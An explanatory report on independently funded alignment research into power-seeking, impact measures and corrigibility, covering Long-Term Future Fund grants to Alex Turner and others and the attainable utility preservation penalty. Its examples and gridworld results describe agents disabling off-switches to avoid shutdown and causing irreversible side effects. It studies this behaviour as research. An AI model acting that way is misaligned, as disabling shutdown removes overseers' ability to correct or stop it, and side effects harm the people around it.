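# Independent Grant-Funded Research on Power-Seeking, Impact Measures and Corrigibility

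## What were these researchers studying, and how independent were they?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial agents act as the people responsible for them intend. From about 2018, a handful of researchers, most outside the large AI companies and established safety institutes, worked on three of its problems: why a capable agent might gather power whatever its goal, how to keep an agent from doing damage on the way to its goal, and what would make an agent let people correct it or switch it off. The best known is Alex Turner, who did the work as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. The researchers posted much of their writing on the Alignment Forum, a moderated website for technical alignment research. Several received money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-funded grantmaker within EA Funds that makes mostly small grants to individuals and small projects.

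### A robot, a vase and a switch

Suppose a robot in a workshop has to fetch a parcel from across the room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and a supervisor by the door has a switch that turns the robot off.

Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole and whether the power is on. In each state the robot can take certain actions, such as stepping left or doing nothing, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, which here is 1 for reaching the parcel and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state. Most models add a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count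 for less. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected total reward.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so a reward after *n* steps counts for 0.9ⁿ. The direct path runs through the vase and takes four steps, so it is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The path around the vase takes six steps and is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the optimal policy goes through the vase. If there is an even chance that the supervisor turns the robot off before it arrives, the direct path is worth only about 0.33. If the robot can first spend one step disabling the switch, it is certain to arrive after five steps. That is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the optimal policy is to disable the switch and then break the vase.

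The robot "would rather" stay on only in the sense that policies which keep it on score higher; the arithmetic includes no fear or wish to live. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, saw the same pattern in gridworlds, which are small test environments laid out like a board. A standard learning agent rewarded for reaching a goal cell shoved a crate irreversibly into a corner in one environment, bumped into a pacing human in another, and disabled an off-switch in a third. Each run lasted at most 20 steps, so the experiments illustrate the logic but provide little evidence about larger systems.

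The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not call for. Adding vases to the reward function protects only the vases, since a designer cannot list everything in a building that matters, and the function gives anything it leaves out a value of zero. Turner and colleagues consider a designer who writes a reward function, sees the robot go wrong, corrects the function and lets the robot try again. Going to the wrong place does little harm in this process, but a better reward function the next day does not undo breaking expensive equipment or injuring a worker. An impact measure is a penalty meant to stop an agent from changing its environment more than its task needs, preferably without anyone specifying beforehand which changes are bad.

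Turner described two hopes for such penalties to Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast. The modest hope was that a robot could do its job in a fragile environment without breaking things. The ambitious hope was that people who cannot write down everything they care about might still get something useful from a far more powerful system if they could limit how much it changes the world. By the time of the interview, he had already become less enthusiastic about the second.

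The disabled switch is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will find the same intermediate steps useful. Disabling the switch would also help if the robot's task involved a cup instead of a parcel, or if it had to polish the floor, because it can't do any of these things without power. The idea goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it as a general thesis in 2012. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an extreme version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined that an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole planet, including its people, into computing hardware. The paper also cites the opposite suspicion, which it associates with Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and others, that people who worry about this are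 attributing human motives to machines.

Both camps had argued mostly in words, though Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had published a formal treatment of one part of the thesis, resource acquisition, in 2016. Turner asked, for a given MDP, under how many reward functions it is optimal to seek power. A proof can settle this counting question without anyone taking a view on machines' goals. Much of the later argument was about the separate question of whether the count predicts anything about the systems people actually build.

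Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept shutdown or modification without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) grant report, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, credits the word to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Soares and three co-authors used it as the title of a 2015 workshop paper. Corrigibility is hard to specify. Suppose the designer tries to make the robot indifferent to its switch by giving it a reward of 1 for being off. If the switch is one step away, pressing it is worth 0.9 and fetching the parcel is worth 0.66, so the robot turns itself off at once instead of fetching the parcel. According to Turner and colleagues, the designer needs an agent that has an incentive to accept shutdown but no incentive to cause it.

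These problems overlap. The robot breaks fewer vases if its supervisor can always stop it in time, and the supervisor cannot correct its reward function later if the robot gains from disabling the switch. Turner (2022) treats the problems together in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He says that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests, and asks whether people could still build capable agents that have limited impact and do not autonomously seek power.

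### Who they were and what they lived on

Turner began his doctorate in 2016 and finished it in 2022. Early on he looked for a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety, regardless of the effect on his funding, and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State became his adviser. The LTFF funded him from the beginning of 2019, again from January 2020 and a third time in 2021. Habryka wrote that the 2020 grant would pay for tuition and living expenses while Turner continued his graduate research. For many doctoral students, a university stipend or an adviser's research grant covers these costs.

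Turner's co-authors on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* were Tadepalli, Logan Smith of Mississippi State University, and Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. Turner and colleagues credit the LTFF and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, with supporting Turner. They also credit the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, with supporting Turner, Shah and Critch, and the US National Science Foundation with supporting Tadepalli. They name no funder for Smith, so there is no basis for calling him grant-funded. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author on *Conservative Agency*, was also at Berkeley, and CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded that paper too. Habryka adds that by 2019 Turner had collaborated on impact measures with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. After his thesis,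 Turner became a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI. He was independent at most in the limited sense that part of his income came from outside his university and he chose his subject before his adviser.

John Wentworth fits the word "independent" much better. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduces him as an independent alignment researcher, with no university or company affiliation, who works on formalising abstraction. His best-known idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the concepts people use are natural enough features of the world that a trained model would probably arrive at similar ones. The hypothesis is indirectly relevant to the three problems because, if it is true, a robot's internal concept of a vase, and perhaps of breaking one, might match its owner's closely enough to use. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*,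 his guide for people who want to do the same, Wentworth wrote that he had received a few LTFF grants and that the fund was the best grantmaker for this kind of work. He expected to make about $90,000 in the year he wrote it, and he set his own research agenda.

Independent research was a stopgap for Adam Shimi. He finished a doctorate on the theory of distributed computing at IRIT, a French computer science institute, in 2020, and then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for a grant to do a year of independent alignment research. Adam Gleave, another of the fund's managers, explains the decision in its *May 2021* (2021) report. Gleave sets a high bar for long-term independent research because he thinks it is hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception for Shimi partly because Shimi already had research experience, partly because Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence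 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the field, was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week, and partly because Shimi wanted a job at an organisation and could not easily find one during the pandemic. Shimi studied goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal at all, a question that most arguments about power-seeking assume is already answered.

Vanessa Kosoy's programme was the most ambitious of the group and the least tied to any one of the three problems. She aimed to develop a general mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment, starting from learning theory, and received an LTFF grant to work on it.

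Koen Holtman, who wrote on corrigibility, is the hardest to classify. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator of grant data, lists a January 2023 award to Holtman Systems Research from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field. An aggregator's entry is weak evidence, and even if it is accurate, a 2023 award does not explain how he supported his earlier work, so it is not grounds for describing that work as grant-funded.

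All of them except Holtman and Smith had LTFF money at some point. Turner used it while earning a degree, Shimi between a doctorate and a job, and Wentworth in place of an employer's salary.

Even a researcher outside every large institution could belong to a community in which the same few people advised, interviewed and funded one another. Turner and colleagues thank Kosoy, Shimi and Filan for comments on their paper, along with Gleave and Hubinger, who both helped decide LTFF grants at some point. Filan's podcast, on which Turner and Wentworth each explained their work at length, had a small LTFF grant for its technical costs. The fund did practice recusal. Hubinger took no part in the vote on Shimi, and Gleave and Habryka took no part in the vote on the podcast.

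### Why they posted on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is a companion to LessWrong, a general discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI. Wentworth recommended LessWrong to newcomers because, he said, its makers had built the current version largely for posts in which writers explain how they actually arrived at an idea, without fully researching every claim. This kind of writing fits poorly in a journal article, but it suits a field in which people are still working out what the questions are. It also lets a researcher without colleagues nearby hear objections early. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, considered weak feedback one of the main risks of long-term independent research, and he advised one grantee to post more unfinished work for that reason.

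Turner had worked this way from the start. He reviewed mathematics textbooks on LessWrong as he read them and asked in public what to study next. He wrote up early ideas about impact measures while still learning the background. Later he wrote *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of Forum posts that explains the same ideas for readers who would not work through the papers. Habryka valued this highly because, in his view, researchers often leave behind clumsy formulations that everyone after them has to struggle with.

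Habryka also wrote, in a 2020 Long-Term Future Fund report, that he had several times spoken to authors who had to remove their papers' most important contributions to alignment during peer review. Often they also had to add material that would confuse readers about the paper's purpose, such as simulations with predictable results. If this was common, it was a strong reason to post papers instead of submitting them. But he named no papers, and he thought most of the fund's other managers did not share his scepticism about working within mainstream machine learning. Turner's experience also suggests that peer review did not always have this effect. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* went through anonymous review and became a spotlight paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and its discussion section still includes a warning that agents of the kind it models would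 generally stop people from deactivating them.

Some of the work was not an obvious fit for a journal. Gleave cited Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, written for the Forum, as an example of research distillation, which means sorting and explaining what others have found. He thought universities and corporate laboratories both reward distillation too little.

Grantmakers read the Forum. Gleave did not know distributed computing well enough to judge Shimi's academic papers, so he relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI. Hubinger began his case for funding Wentworth with his favourite of Wentworth's posts, "Alignment By Default". Turner, a doctoral student, needed conference papers as well as posts, and he produced both. Wentworth had no degree committee or department to satisfy, so posts could be his only published work.

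## Who paid for the work, and on what grounds?

When Turner first applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2019, he was a third-year doctoral student living on a teaching assistantship. He asked for one or more terms of funding to spend more time on alignment research. In September 2020 the fund's managers said they wanted to keep focusing on requests like this because private donors had no easy way to pay a single researcher, and large grantmakers such as the Open Philanthropy Project did little at that scale.

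The money came from people who donate through EA Funds, and some of them had doubts about how the managers spent it. In a 2020 EA Funds survey, donors rated how likely they were to recommend the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to a friend at an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. That probably understates their satisfaction, since some gave a low score only because their friends have no interest in the far future. But some donors had not realised how many grants went to AI risk, and some would have preferred grants to established institutions. The managers stood by the AI grants. EA Funds stopped suggesting a default split on its donation page, so donors had to choose the LTFF actively.

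### How the fund reached a decision

Applicants described their project, proposed a budget and, ideally, named people who could vouch for the work. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report covers a round in which the managers took applications for about a month, then reopened the round for two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The fund paid 21 recipients, including Turner, a total of $875,150 in that round, and the donation equaled about four-fifths of that amount.

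Habryka described the next stage in August 2019, in an Effective Altruism Forum thread titled *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. The managers kept a spreadsheet of applications, where each of them could vote and suggest an amount. Anyone who saw a possible conflict of interest, their own or a colleague's, added a comment, and the other managers decided whether the person concerned should stay out of the vote. Any one manager could veto a grant. The fund had no precise written definition of a conflict at that point. A year later, EA Funds was still working on a policy with stricter rules for grants to managers' acquaintances.

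One manager usually did most of the investigating, by reading the applicant's work and asking other researchers about it. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager in 2021, estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate. Managers relied mostly on judgement. In 2023 a fund representative, answering questions about *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, guessed that managers made explicit cost-benefit estimates for 5–20% of grants. The representative also said that one manager often handles similar applications. Habryka wrote up all three grants that Turner received as a doctoral student.

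The managers voted independently and then talked until they agreed, but in 2019 their decision was only a recommendation. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) explains that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then ran EA Funds, still had to check that each grant fitted its charitable purposes and that it could practically make the payment. The managers recommended $923,150 in that round, of which CEA did not pay $48,000, meant for two projects. One was a project to prevent burnout, which did not meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual. The other was to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to winners of mathematics olympiads, and a private donor paid for it before CEA had decided.

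The fund published its reasons for making grants. In 2019, the manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the case for it. By late 2020, the managers were showing each write-up to the grantee before publishing it, and they could refer anyone who objected to a public write-up to a private donor. They occasionally made anonymous grants, and for the first one they asked Rohin Shah, a co-author of Turner's who was not a member of the fund, to review the decision.

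Habryka said in 2019 that he could have given more publicly defensible arguments for some of his recommendations, but that he had tried to describe the reasoning that actually persuaded him. His reports are therefore unusually good evidence of why the fund made a grant, but much weaker evidence of how strongly anyone on the fund disagreed, because he was the main supporter of the grants he wrote about and the fund rarely published votes.

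### Three grants to Turner

The fund paid Turner the first $30,000 on March 21, 2019, eleven days before the term he wanted it for began. He had told the fund about attainable utility preservation (AUP), the impact measure he had designed the previous summer. AUP penalises changes in an agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. He wanted an equation that captures what it means for an agent to change its environment. His test case was an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and a good impact measure would stop it after a few thousand. He also planned to work on corrigibility and mild optimisation, two topics from a MIRI research agenda. Mild optimisation means getting an agent to do a task well enough without taking the task to an extreme.

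Habryka liked how Turner worked. Turner studied in public, started on real sub-problems long before he had covered the mathematics usually called essential, and quickly produced something new. But Habryka thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core alignment problems, and other researchers he had talked to agreed. He also feared that it could draw attention away from better approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process, not his subject.

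Habryka had also talked to researchers whose judgement he trusted and who were excited about impact measures. He wrote that without them he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large. He did not have time to form a view of the field that he trusted more than theirs. He did not name them or say how many people he had consulted on either side, so outsiders cannot tell whether he followed a majority or a few enthusiasts.

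Still, he gave more reasons than some of his colleagues. In the same round Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended $30,000 each for three people doing independent conceptual research on AI safety. He gave nearly the same two reasons each time, that their research directions were promising and that he learned a lot whenever he talked with them. Zhu disclosed that he had founded a software company with one of the three. The plan was for MIRI researchers to assess the quality of all three people's work. Six of the round's 21 grants were for exactly $30,000, which looks more like a customary sum than the result of six separate budgets.

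Turner's second $30,000 grant was for understanding when and why proposed AI designs seek power over their environment. The managers made it in January 2020, outside the regular schedule, and reported it in September. By then Habryka had followed Turner's work closely for a year. He still had what he called high-level concerns, but he was more confident that Turner saw the philosophical problems with impact measures, and "substantially more open" to the idea that studying them might turn up something interesting. Several people had also told him that Turner's work had changed how they thought about alignment.

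Habryka also argued that a grant changes little when everyone already thinks an approach is good, because somebody will probably work on it anyway, whereas a person willing to try a promising approach that most people doubt is hard to replace. This argument would favour every unpopular idea equally unless there were a separate reason to think the approach was promising. Habryka based that judgement on Turner's results so far and the opinions of others.

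The third $30,000 grant, in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, was for continuing and perhaps finishing the formal work on impact measures. Habryka wrote that he had not looked into it in much more detail, because he had examined the earlier applications closely and the case was very similar. Most of his write-up quotes the earlier two. He added that since then Turner had continued to produce research that seemed "pretty good" to him and had helped other promising researchers get started, and that more referees had praised the work.

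Habryka was also giving the fund less of his time. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, he had explained that he was less excited about what the fund could add at the margin. This may have affected how closely he looked at Turner's third application, but that is a guess, and a light check on a repeat applicant is normal anyway. The three grants should not count as three separate judgments of the work, because one manager made the case each time, mostly on the same grounds. He also never claimed to share Turner's view of what mattered most.

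### Kosoy, Wentworth, Shimi and Reber

The fund's other grants to independent theorists in this period varied much more in size.

| Recipient | Amount | Report | Case written by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | April 2019 | Habryka | Thesis on mild optimisation and corrigibility |
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | September 2020 | Habryka | When and why AI designs seek power |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | November 2020 | Habryka | Mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment |
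| Alex Turner | $30,000 | May 2021 | Habryka | Formalising side-effect avoidance |
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | May 2021 | Gleave | A year of independent research |
| John Wentworth | $35,000 | May 2021 | Hubinger | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| David Reber | $3,273 | May 2021 | Hubinger | Extensions of a conservative learning agent |

Kosoy's grant was the largest, and the manager who recommended it knew the least about its subject. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report that he did not fully understand her research agenda and had relied mainly on references from people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a few other independent researchers. Nearly all of them thought her approach was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the best one available. Habryka knew some of her other research and admired her criticism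 of other people's work. He was more excited about this grant than any other in that round.

Relying on references disadvantages people without connections. In the August 2019 thread, a commenter asked why the fund had supported so few of the people who posted interesting work on LessWrong, and named Wentworth and Hubinger among those worth funding. The commenter thought only Turner and David Manheim had much of a public record online among the independent AI safety researchers funded in that year's first two rounds. Habryka answered that he was usually excited when active contributors applied, but that few did. Some grantees had come through Zhu's networking.

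Another participant, who was on the commenter's list, had applied once without much effort, and the fund had declined. He said he had no references because he did not know many people in the research community. He suspected that people who post online are slightly more isolated than others, since they would otherwise get their feedback from colleagues. He thought the effect was small, and one person's account is not enough to establish a larger one. But his account shows how a fund set up partly for researchers outside institutions could end up depending on the opinions of people inside them.

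Wentworth did apply, and by 2021 his work was well known. Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score, and one did not score it. Hubinger, a guest manager that year, found the project very exciting, although he did not expect it to change his mind much about whether trained models share people's concepts. He also cited the enthusiasm of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski and called MIRI researchers a good group to consult on this kind of work. Hubinger worked at MIRI himself, so he was citing colleagues.

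Habryka wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if the project had bored him, because researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" that lets them pursue ideas other people do not find exciting. He made much the same case for Manheim, who led an $80,000 project on the structure of AI risk. When he first funded Manheim, in 2019, he was not excited about the proposal but trusted Manheim's sense of what to work on.

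The comparison with tenure is limited, because a university grants tenure after years of review and cannot easily take it back, while Wentworth got $35,000 and would have to apply again for more. Hubinger described something closer to a presumption in favour of people with a track record. That is a good policy if people who chose good problems before will keep choosing them. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it beyond Wentworth's own posts.

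Reber's grant stretched the idea further, because it relied on someone else's track record. He wanted to build a working demonstration of an agent that Michael Cohen and colleagues had described in a theoretical paper on conservative behaviour. Hubinger suspected that the paper's guarantees would fail in deep learning, where designers cannot tightly control what kind of agent training produces. But Cohen had done useful work and was keen to collaborate, and Hubinger thought the same tenure argument applied. The project would also teach Reber something, and the grant was small because Reber had already found money elsewhere.

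Gleave presumed the opposite, so an applicant had to offer something that made up for working alone, as Shimi did with his mentor and his plan to find a job. Joe Collman, who received $25,000 in September 2020 for work on AI safety through debate, had a collaborator at OpenAI. Gleave worried that Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations. He also doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition of goal-directedness that everyone accepts, but he expected the attempt to expose unstated assumptions.

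By those standards Wentworth was a risky choice, since Hubinger's write-up includes no mentor and no plan to join an organisation. He received the money anyway, and his scores were among the highest of any applicant that year. Either the other managers gave Gleave's worry less weight or Wentworth's record outweighed it.

Gleave had another doubt about paying for doctorates. Governments, universities and advisers fund most good doctoral students, so those who apply to a small charity are disproportionately the ones other funders have rejected. Turner was not one of these, because he already had the assistantship, and the fund was mainly buying his time. In May 2021 Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year for an anonymous Oxford student might produce two to eight more hours of useful work a week, or one hour for every $50 to $200. He would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical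 junior safety researcher's time, mildly in favour at $100, and inclined against it at $200. Gleave never applied this to Turner, but to meet the $100 rate he mildly favoured, a $30,000 grant would have had to free at least 300 hours, or about six hours a week for a year.

### Prizes, a camp and a mentorship programme

Turner's other support from this period is harder to trace. Habryka's three write-ups do not mention the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for published alignment research that could have been one source, and the parts of Turner's 2019 application that the fund published name only the teaching assistantship. These documents do not mention a 2018 internship at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, either. An internship there would fit, since Turner dated his design of AUP to that summer and soon wrote a paper on it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, but this is only an inference.

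The LTFF also funded AI Safety Camp, which brings together selected applicants, online or in person, to find out whether this kind of research suits them. It gave the camp $25,000 in the first round of 2019, supported it again in a later round, and gave it $85,000 in 2021. Reber planned to do his project there. Habryka worried from the start about personal conflicts at a long residential event, and later that participants had too little contact with experienced researchers. Everyone at the second camp had produced something, such as a paper or a code repository, but as far as he could see, no alignment researcher had commented on any of it.

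Before the 2021 grant, he sent a survey to some former participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. Some reported very large benefits, and none reported noticing serious harm. Everyone he reached thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done. He still thought the mentorship was lacking.

This was weak evidence that the camp had succeeded. Habryka did not say how many people responded or compare them with applicants who had not attended, and he sought out alumni who had done well, which made a favourable answer more likely. It was better evidence that the camp did little damage, which was most of what he needed. He had concluded that newcomers wanted more events like this than anyone was offering, so a mediocre camp was not displacing a better one.

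The MATS programme, then called SERI MATS, paired promising newcomers with established researchers for eight weeks. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) account of its grants from January 2022 onwards, lists $316,000 for the programme in June 2022. Its seven mentors then included Wentworth and Hubinger. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, wrote that it had far more qualified applicants than places and that the vast majority of participants reported a good experience. Its weakness was that, unlike an internship, it did not lead naturally into a job with a manager. Many participants went on to receive LTFF grants for independent work, so the programme also supplied its funder with new applicants.

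### The 2022 and 2023 grants

The sums for individuals rose sharply. Wentworth received $180,000, five times his 2021 grant, in September 2022 for a year's research on applications of natural abstraction. Kosoy received another $100,000 in April 2023 to cover half of her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. One researcher received $30,000 in January 2023 to develop a research agenda on corrigibility over 18 months. The fund also made two grants of $40,000 in 2022 to a Logan Smith, the second for work on shard theory, which tries to explain how training with rewards forms a system's values. He is very probably Turner's co-author on the power-seeking paper, since Turner was also working on shard theory. The grants came well after the first version of that paper.

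Parikh explained that managers often set such figures by estimating what the person could earn in industry for similar work and offering about 70% of it. Habryka thought self-employed researchers should get 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance and administration. Grants to independent researchers now had to replace a salary, unlike Turner's doctoral grants.

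Turner's first grant after the doctorate, in 2022, was a $31,500 supplement to a research fellowship at CHAI. The next year the fund approved a $220,000 stipend for research on shard theory and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Year-long stipend for research into shard theory and mechanistic interpretability*, the same team of grantmakers admitted that the amount was high for them and justified it by Turner's earning potential and the quality of his earlier research. They date the award to January 2023, while Bergal and colleagues date it to April and say the fund had not yet paid it.

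Habryka's reasons for the $220,000 were much the same as those he gave in 2019. He still disagreed strongly with the research directions Turner chose, had never been excited by the formal work on power-seeking and was not very excited by shard theory. But he counted the grants to Turner among the best the fund had made in recent years. Habryka had expected Turner's approach to be fruitless, and Turner had got more out of it than Habryka thought possible. Habryka considered it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could predict. His list of Turner's earlier grants leaves out the one from 2019, and he wrote that only one of them had a public write-up, although he had published three.

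In March 2023 the fund also made a grant to a team that Turner led. Bergal and colleagues put it at $115,411, which covered stipends, travel and office space for five people. The team proposed to write new motivations into a policy network, a neural network that chooses an agent's actions, by finding and controlling the internal signals that influence its decisions. The project was not about impact measures or corrigibility. Habryka linked the grant to the team's post on steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a network's internal activity to change how it behaves. This time he also liked the research direction. He called it an obvious thing to try that might help, and he wanted far more people in the field to try it.

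## How does attainable utility preservation limit side effects, and how well did it work?

When the Long-Term Future Fund first gave Turner a grant, he was refining attainable utility preservation (AUP), his second attempt at the broken vase problem, in which the designer cannot list everything the robot should leave alone.

### From permitted changes to attainable goals

Turner's first attempt, in 2018, was whitelisting, which lists permitted changes instead of forbidden ones. The agent estimates the probability that each object it sees is a vase, a chair, a heap of shards and so on. If its estimates shift in a way the whitelist does not allow, such as from vase to shards, it receives a penalty proportional to the shift. An omission from the list therefore makes the agent less useful but no more destructive. Turner tested this in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of at most 5 by 5 cells.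 An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects, while the whitelisting agent broke almost none, though it failed up to ten levels when Turner added the most noise to its readings of the objects.

The method penalises every unlisted change, whoever causes it, so the agent scores better if it also stops people from changing things. Turner called this defect clinginess. In the comments under his post *Worrying about the Vase*, Abram Demski of MIRI called it the most damning of the flaws, because a safeguard should at least not make a well-behaved agent worse. Another commenter suggested penalising only the changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replied that this would not be enough, because the agent would still lose points for people's reactions to what it does.

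Over the same summer, Turner gave up trying to separate the agent's effects on the world from everyone else's and decided to measure how much an action changes what the agent could later achieve. Painting one car pink leaves almost every other goal as reachable as before, while turning all available matter into pink cars puts nearly every other goal out of reach. Turner also counted acquiring a lot of money or computing power as impact, because it makes most goals easier to achieve.

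His first formal version added up the changes over every goal that a computer program could express, gave simpler goals more weight, and used the impact of making one paperclip as its unit. Nobody could calculate that for a real environment, so the versions he tested use a small number of goals. He explained the idea to a wider audience in *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of posts. There he claimed that an impact measure would be the first proposed safeguard that might keep a powerful agent with a flawed objective from ruining things, whatever that objective was. He also stated the aim in plain words, saying that the agent should do its task without gaining power.

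### The penalty, with an example

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) have the designer write a reward function *R* for the task and supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need not resemble what the designer cares about. For each auxiliary reward function *Rᵢ*, the agent learns a value *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward it could expect under *Rᵢ* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then followed the optimal policy for *Rᵢ*.

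The penalty for an action compares these values with the values after doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the absolute differences:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) |

Rewards have no natural unit. Doubling every number in an auxiliary reward function leaves its optimal policy unchanged but doubles its share of the penalty. The agent therefore divides the penalty by a scale, such as the total value of doing nothing, then multiplies it by a number λ that the designer sets, and subtracts the result from the task reward:

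Scale(*s*) = Σᵢ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

*R*AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

As a hypothetical case, put the workshop robot directly in front of the vase. The path through the vase is worth 0.656 and the path around it 0.531. The robot has three auxiliary goals, with invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Walk into the vase | Step around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on a shelf | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 |
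| Keep the floor clean | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reach the window | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Walking into the vase changes the three values by 0.60, 0.40 and 0.06, a total of 1.06. Stepping around it changes them by 0.06, 0 and 0.06, a total of 0.12. Dividing by the scale of 2.00 gives penalties of 0.53 and 0.06. To keep the example simple, no other step adds a penalty and this one is not discounted. With λ at 0.5, the direct path is worth 0.656 − 0.265 = 0.391 and the detour 0.531 − 0.030 = 0.501, so the robot goes around. With λ at 0.1, the direct path is worth 0.603 and the detour 0.525, so the robot breaks the vase. The designer doesn't have to specify that breaking vases is bad, as long as breaking one puts some of the auxiliary goals out of reach and λ is large enough.

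AUP also penalizes the robot for getting closer to the window. Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses because of the off-switch. Suppose the supervisor is about to turn the robot off. If the robot does nothing, it can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, so its value for each one falls to zero. If it hides, those values stay high. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, but AUP penalizes the difference between hiding and doing nothing. AUP also penalizes a robot that turns itself off when nobody was going to, because that lowers every value. In principle, then, the penalty discourages the robot from resisting shutdown without encouraging it to cause one.

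### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in the crate, pacing human and off-switch environments, and in two others that check whether the penalty itself causes problems. In one, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back on the belt. In the other, a pallet is moving towards a person who should receive it, and the side effect is blocking the pallet. The agents usually had 30 random auxiliary reward functions. They received 1 point for completing the task, and the researchers subtracted 2 points for the side effect in a score hidden from the agents.

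The researchers also changed one design choice at a time:

| Agent | Point of comparison | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with planning | Doing nothing from now on | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without planning | Doing nothing for one step | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
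| AUP, starting state | The world at the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, full inaction | The world had the agent never acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Doing nothing from now on | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | The world had the agent never acted, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Most of the failures have simple causes. The full inaction comparison measures the agent's effects against what would have happened if it had never acted, in which case the vase would be broken. An agent that has rescued the vase is therefore penalized for as long as the vase stays intact, and putting it back on the belt ends the penalty. A comparison with the starting state counts a pallet's own movement as a change, so the agent gains by stopping the pallet.

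AUP without planning failed the off-switch test because it looks only one step ahead. The agent had two steps to disable the switch, so it could do nothing at the first and still disable it at the second. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is 1. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 250. The planning version simulated nine steps ahead, so its comparison included the shutdown. It also had a perfect model of its tiny world, which a real-world robot would not have.

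Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind, penalises an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. It did worse than AUP on two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and penalised gains in reachability as well as losses. The experiment therefore supports those two choices much more than it supports measuring attainable goals instead of reachable states. The stronger argument for AUP is that it takes less computation, because it needs values only for the goals the designer supplies, while relative reachability needs a figure for every pair of states.

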